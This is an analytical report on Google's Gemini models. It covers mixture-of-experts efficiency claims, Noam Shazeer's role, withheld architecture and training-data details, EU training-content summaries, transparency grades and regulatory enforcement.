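### What Google claims for MoE in Gemini

When Google announced Gemini 1.5, it described 1.5 Pro as comparable in quality to 1.0 Ultra while using less compute, but it gave no figure for the reduction. The two models were also a generation apart, so better data or training methods could account for part of the improvement. Isolating the effect of MoE would require comparing sparse and dense versions of 1.5 Pro that were otherwise identical, and Google has not published such a comparison.

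*Gemini 2.5* claims more generally that sparsity separates a model's capacity from its computation and serving cost per token. This is clearly right for arithmetic, since adding experts hardly changes the work per token if k stays the same. The claim is less complete for serving cost, which also includes memory and moving data between chips.

The number of users a chip serves at once also affects how many parameters it has to read. When the chip generates text for one person, it reads only 8 of the 128 routed experts in a layer like Gemma's for each token. If it instead processes 32 tokens from different users together, and the router spreads them evenly and independently, the chance that none of them uses a particular expert is (1 − 8/128)³², or about 13%. The chip then has to read about 112 of the 128 experts. Each token still requires little arithmetic, but most of the saving in reading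 parameters is gone, at least until the batch is large enough to spread those reads over many tokens.

A larger figure, a saving of 10 to 100 times, is attributed to Google's August 2025 work on energy per prompt. It is unconfirmed, and anyone citing it should first check the original wording. That range would be plausible if it compared an MoE model with a dense model of the same total size, since it would mean that 1% to 10% of the MoE model's parameters were active. But few developers would build such a dense model, so a smaller one of equal quality is the more useful comparison, and the saving would be lower. The figure also would not measure how much energy MoE saves in Gemini.

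Distillation is a separate source of efficiency. The smaller Gemini 2.5 models learn from shortened lists of a teacher model's next-token probabilities. The Gemini Team calls these lists "k-sparse", but k here is the number of possible next tokens in each list, not the number of experts, and a dense model could learn from them just as well. The Gemini Team says that storing the lists multiplies storage and data throughput demands by k, but considers the gain in quality worth it.

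Fedus and colleagues distilled an MoE model of 3.8 billion parameters into a dense model of 223 million. The dense model kept about 30% of the MoE model's advantage over an ordinary model of the same size.

### Shazeer's part in Gemini

The documented link between Shazeer and Gemini's design consists mainly of citations. Shazeer co-wrote three of the eight MoE papers that the Gemini Team cites in *Gemini 2.5*: the 2017 MoE paper, *GShard* and *Switch Transformers*. For multi-query attention, the 1.0 report cites a 2019 paper by Shazeer, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. These citations establish an intellectual debt but do not identify Gemini's routing method, because the cited papers differ on details such as the value of k and whether softmax comes before or after the choice of experts.

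Shazeer was not at Google when it released Gemini 1.0 or when it announced Gemini 1.5, the first MoE version. He had joined the company in 2000 and helped build LaMDA, an early chatbot. According to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, he left in frustration at Google's slowness in turning LaMDA into a product, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI* (exchange4media, 2026) dates his departure to 2021 and his return to August 2024. Google brought him back as part of a licensing deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

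Shazeer therefore probably influenced 1.5 through published methods and former colleagues. This is an inference, supported by the continuity among Google's researchers. The 1.0 report lists Jeff Dean, a co-author of the 2017 MoE paper, as a technical lead. Lepikhin, Fedus and Zoph, who had written earlier MoE papers with Shazeer, co-authored *GLaM* without him. Lepikhin is also listed among the contributors to Gemma 4.

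Shazeer could have had a more direct role after August 2024. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, report that Google made him a co-lead of Gemini that year and that he has been credited as a key figure in narrowing the gap with ChatGPT. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out during this period. The press accounts don't attribute any specific architectural change to him, and a co-lead is responsible for much more than the design of one layer.

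On 17 June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. Chang (2026), in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*, describes his new work as research into methods of building models, and 智东西's *突发！谷歌Gemini联席负责人，被OpenAI挖了* (2026) gives his job title as Lead for Architecture Research. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model about three months later. Shazeer may have worked on its early stages, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

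## What Google withholds about architecture and training data

An engineer who wanted to rebuild Gemini from Google's documents would lack most of the numbers that define the model. An auditor would learn what kinds of data went into it, but would find very few named sources. This checklist covers Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

| What a reader would need | Status | What Google has published |
|---|---|---|
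| Total parameters | Withheld | Nothing for these models; figures only for a few small earlier ones, such as Gemini 1.0 Nano |
| Active parameters | Withheld | Nothing |
| Number of experts | Withheld | Nothing |
| Routing rule | Partly disclosed | The model learns to choose experts for each token; Google omits how many it chooses and how it scores them |
| Training tokens | Withheld as a number | For Gemini 3 Pro, an EU form with three very broad size bands |
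| Data mixture | Partly disclosed | Kinds of data, without proportions |
| Named sources | Partly disclosed | Google's crawlers, chats in Gemini Apps, and Gemini models that generated synthetic data; no websites, public datasets or licensing partners |
| Compute | Partly disclosed | Type of chip and, for 2.5, the size of each cluster; no total |
| Date the data ends | Disclosed | January 2025 for both |

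### Training hardware

Google is much more open about its training hardware. The Gemini Team reports in *Gemini 2.5* that it trained the models on TPUv5p chips, which Google designs. The chips were in several clusters, or pods, of 8,960 each, spread over more than one data centre. They spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went on reconfiguring the system after failures, and the other half on rare cases when reconfiguration failed.

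Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Earlier systems waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines, but this system lost only tens of seconds before continuing with fewer chips, at about 97% of full speed, until the failed group recovered. Some chips also produced wrong numbers without reporting an error, so the system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats were due to faulty hardware, or roughly one in 6,700 of all training steps.

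These figures would help an engineer who runs a large cluster, but they do not give the total compute. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it reaches. Google gives the number of chips in a pod, but not the number of pods or the length of the run. The description would fit both two pods running for one month and eight pods running for three months, which would do 12 times the computation. The 93.4% figure doesn't show how close the chips came to their top speed, because it measures time, and a chip can be busy throughout a run while working well below its top speed.

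The same report covers the pre-training data in one paragraph. It lists web documents, code, images, audio and video, and mentions new methods for filtering data and removing duplicates but does not describe them.

The Gemini 3 Pro model card gives less detail about hardware than the 2.5 report. Google DeepMind says only that it used TPUs, without giving the chip model or the number of chips. But the card lists several kinds of training data that the 2.5 report does not mention, including licensed data and data from users of Google's products.

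### The EU summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Gemini 3 Pro entered the EU market in November 2025, and version 1 of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026.

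The form has three size bands for each medium. The text bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The middle band for text covers a 10,000-fold range and the top band has no upper limit, so readers can learn little about the dataset's size from a tick in any box.

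Google's descriptions of its sources are also general:

| Kind of source | What Google discloses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Educational, government, legal and research sectors | The names of the large datasets, which the form requests |
| Unlicensed private datasets from third parties | Educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics | The suppliers |
| Crawled websites | A link to Google's list of crawlers, and the same four sectors | The domain names |
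| User data | Data from users of Google products, "such as" chats in Gemini Apps | The full list of products |
| Synthetic data | The Gemini 3 models, and possibly internal ones | Which model produced data for which |
| Other data | Data from Google's business operations and workforce | Almost everything else |

The missing domain names matter most to outsiders. Under the template, a developer should list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content scraped. Google instead writes that the most relevant domains "include" public websites in the four sectors. That wording doesn't rule out news sites, shops or forums, and website owners can't use it to find out whether Google trained on their pages.

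Google does disclose some ways for publishers to opt out. It says it honours robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers may collect from a site. A separate setting, Google-Extended, lets publishers decide whether Google may use content crawled from their sites to train the models behind Gemini Apps and its business platform.

One document covers at least eight models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which makes some answers hard to interpret. Google answers the question about when it last acquired training data with Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, and adds that it may update models later. It gives no date for 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026. Google also lists the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data for the same family. This may mean that Gemini 3 Pro generated data for its successors.

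### How outsiders grade the disclosures

The first complaint was that Google had no summary. Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the policy organisation Open Future compared the data descriptions for new models from Google, OpenAI and Mistral with the template in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), and found that none came close to the required detail. They suspected that the companies were buying time, since enforcement would not begin until August 2026. Researchers still could not find a summary from Google in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The July date fits Open Future's suspicion but doesn't prove a motive.

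The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) now grades every summary it finds. AIAL's *Methodology* has 242 questions, which the researchers weighted from 1 to 25 by how important they judged each one to be. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score depends on how easily people can find and understand the information. A C+ requires at least 60% of the available points and a C at least 50%. The researchers assume that a developer's statements are true unless the document contradicts itself, so the grades measure how well a company filled in the form, and a false answer could still score well.

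These are some of the grades in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* as of early December 2026:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
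| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Google does slightly better than OpenAI and Anthropic, its closest competitors. Gemma 4 gets the same grades as Gemini 3 Pro even though Google publishes far more about Gemma's architecture, so that openness evidently doesn't extend to training data.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) objects to Google's use of one summary for a whole model family, because models within a family can differ significantly. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for related models, and these often reveal important differences. The objection is persuasive for Gemini, given the unclear dates and synthetic data. However, Google is no worse than other developers on domain names, since the researchers found that none had named the websites they crawled.

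By December, AIAL had listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could not find one. Fourteen were Google's, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini Omni. The list is preliminary and open to dispute. It includes what appears to be Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though Google names that model in its family summary.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, that cover topics from data to the effects of using a model. Google scored six points lower than in 2024 and ended in a middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36. Three of the seven (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30, so the other four (Google, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI) must have averaged about 40. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list,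 although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have different incentives.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google no points for information about the model itself. A company earns the point for basic properties only if it discloses all of the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, so Google gets no credit for naming the inputs or calling the model a sparse MoE.

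Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 and the score for each. Google earned 5 of the 20 points for data, with credit for its answers on crawlers and opt-out rules, notice to users, the sources and purpose of synthetic data, and the purpose of its filtering. Google answered only "We do not disclose this" when asked about the size of the training data and its mix of languages.

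### The dispute over the Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Critics have also accused Google of publishing its documents too late. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, apparently breaking Google's promises to governments. Google published a six-page card about a week later, three weeks after the model's release.

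Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its commitments, and said that a fuller report would follow "once per model family".

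That report came out in June, but in August 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name the outside organisations that test each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5.

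The critics were right that the model card came late, after people were already using the model. But their main concern was safety testing. A timely, thorough safety report could have met most of their demands without disclosing the number of experts or naming any websites in the training data.

### Google's reasons for secrecy

Google has cited trade secrets and security as its main reasons for withholding information. When it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers in 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that having to expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe (Agence Europe, *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*). In its answers for the Transparency Index, Google argued that detailed information about training data would help attackers plant harmful material in the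 data or extract private information.

The trade-secret argument is strong for the architecture. Knowing the number of experts, the routing rule and the parameter counts could save a competitor many expensive experiments. It also has some force for compute and training tokens, because these two figures together reveal a third. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so:

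compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If Google disclosed that it trained a model on 20 trillion tokens using 10²⁵ operations (both figures are invented), anyone could divide 10²⁵ by 6 × 20 trillion and estimate that the model had about 83 billion active parameters. Google could publish either figure alone without revealing the parameter count, so keeping that count secret doesn't justify withholding both.

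A list of websites, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about the network. Open Future argues that even a complete summary of training data would expose no trade secrets, since every large developer trains on roughly the same public web. Nobody can check this while no developer publishes such a list, and Google may be an exception. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the EU was investigating whether Google gives itself "privileged access" to online content for AI. Google replied that the investigation "risks stifling innovation". If Google has better access than its rivals, a list of its sources could be commercially valuable, but it would also be evidence in that dispute.

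The European Commission had already considered trade secrets when it designed the template, according to its *General FAQ*. The European Federation of Journalists thinks the Commission conceded too much, because developers have to list only the top 10% of domains and can still claim trade secrecy. Google does not claim trade secrecy in its answer about domain names.

Security is a reasonable concern for sites that anyone can edit, because an attacker who knows that Google trains on such a site could plant text there before the next crawl. But a list from a finished crawl can't help anyone alter the data Google has already collected, and attackers can easily guess that Google crawls the largest public sites. Google also cited security as a reason not to name the products that supplied user data for Gemini 2.5. A year later, it named Gemini Apps chats as an example in the EU summary for Gemini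 3 Pro, so at least that detail was apparently safe to release.

Google has offered little justification for other omissions. When asked what it pays for licensed data, it answered only that it does not publish the information. It did not say that its contracts forbid disclosure, an explanation for which the Index gives companies a point. Google also did not disclose where the people who produce or label its data work or how they are paid, and referred instead to general guidelines that recommend paying more than the local living wage. These facts seem unlikely to help a competitor copy Gemini's design.

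Secrecy about training sources can have legal consequences. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, advises that court but does not bind it. It treats the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because no evidence supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A list of domains might have provided such evidence, but only if the publisher's sites were among the top 10%.

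### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. For models on the market before August 2025, which should include Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries.

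Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission did not name the companies, and Google did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was among them. Neither account mentions a fine or a finding against Google.

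It is unconfirmed whether Gemini 4 has a summary. Google's July document predates the model's release and does not name it. AIAL does not list Gemini 4 among the summaries it has graded, is still evaluating or considers missing. Google could argue that the Gemini 3 Pro summary covers later models based on Gemini 3 Pro, but that argument would not apply to Gemini 4 if Google trained it separately.
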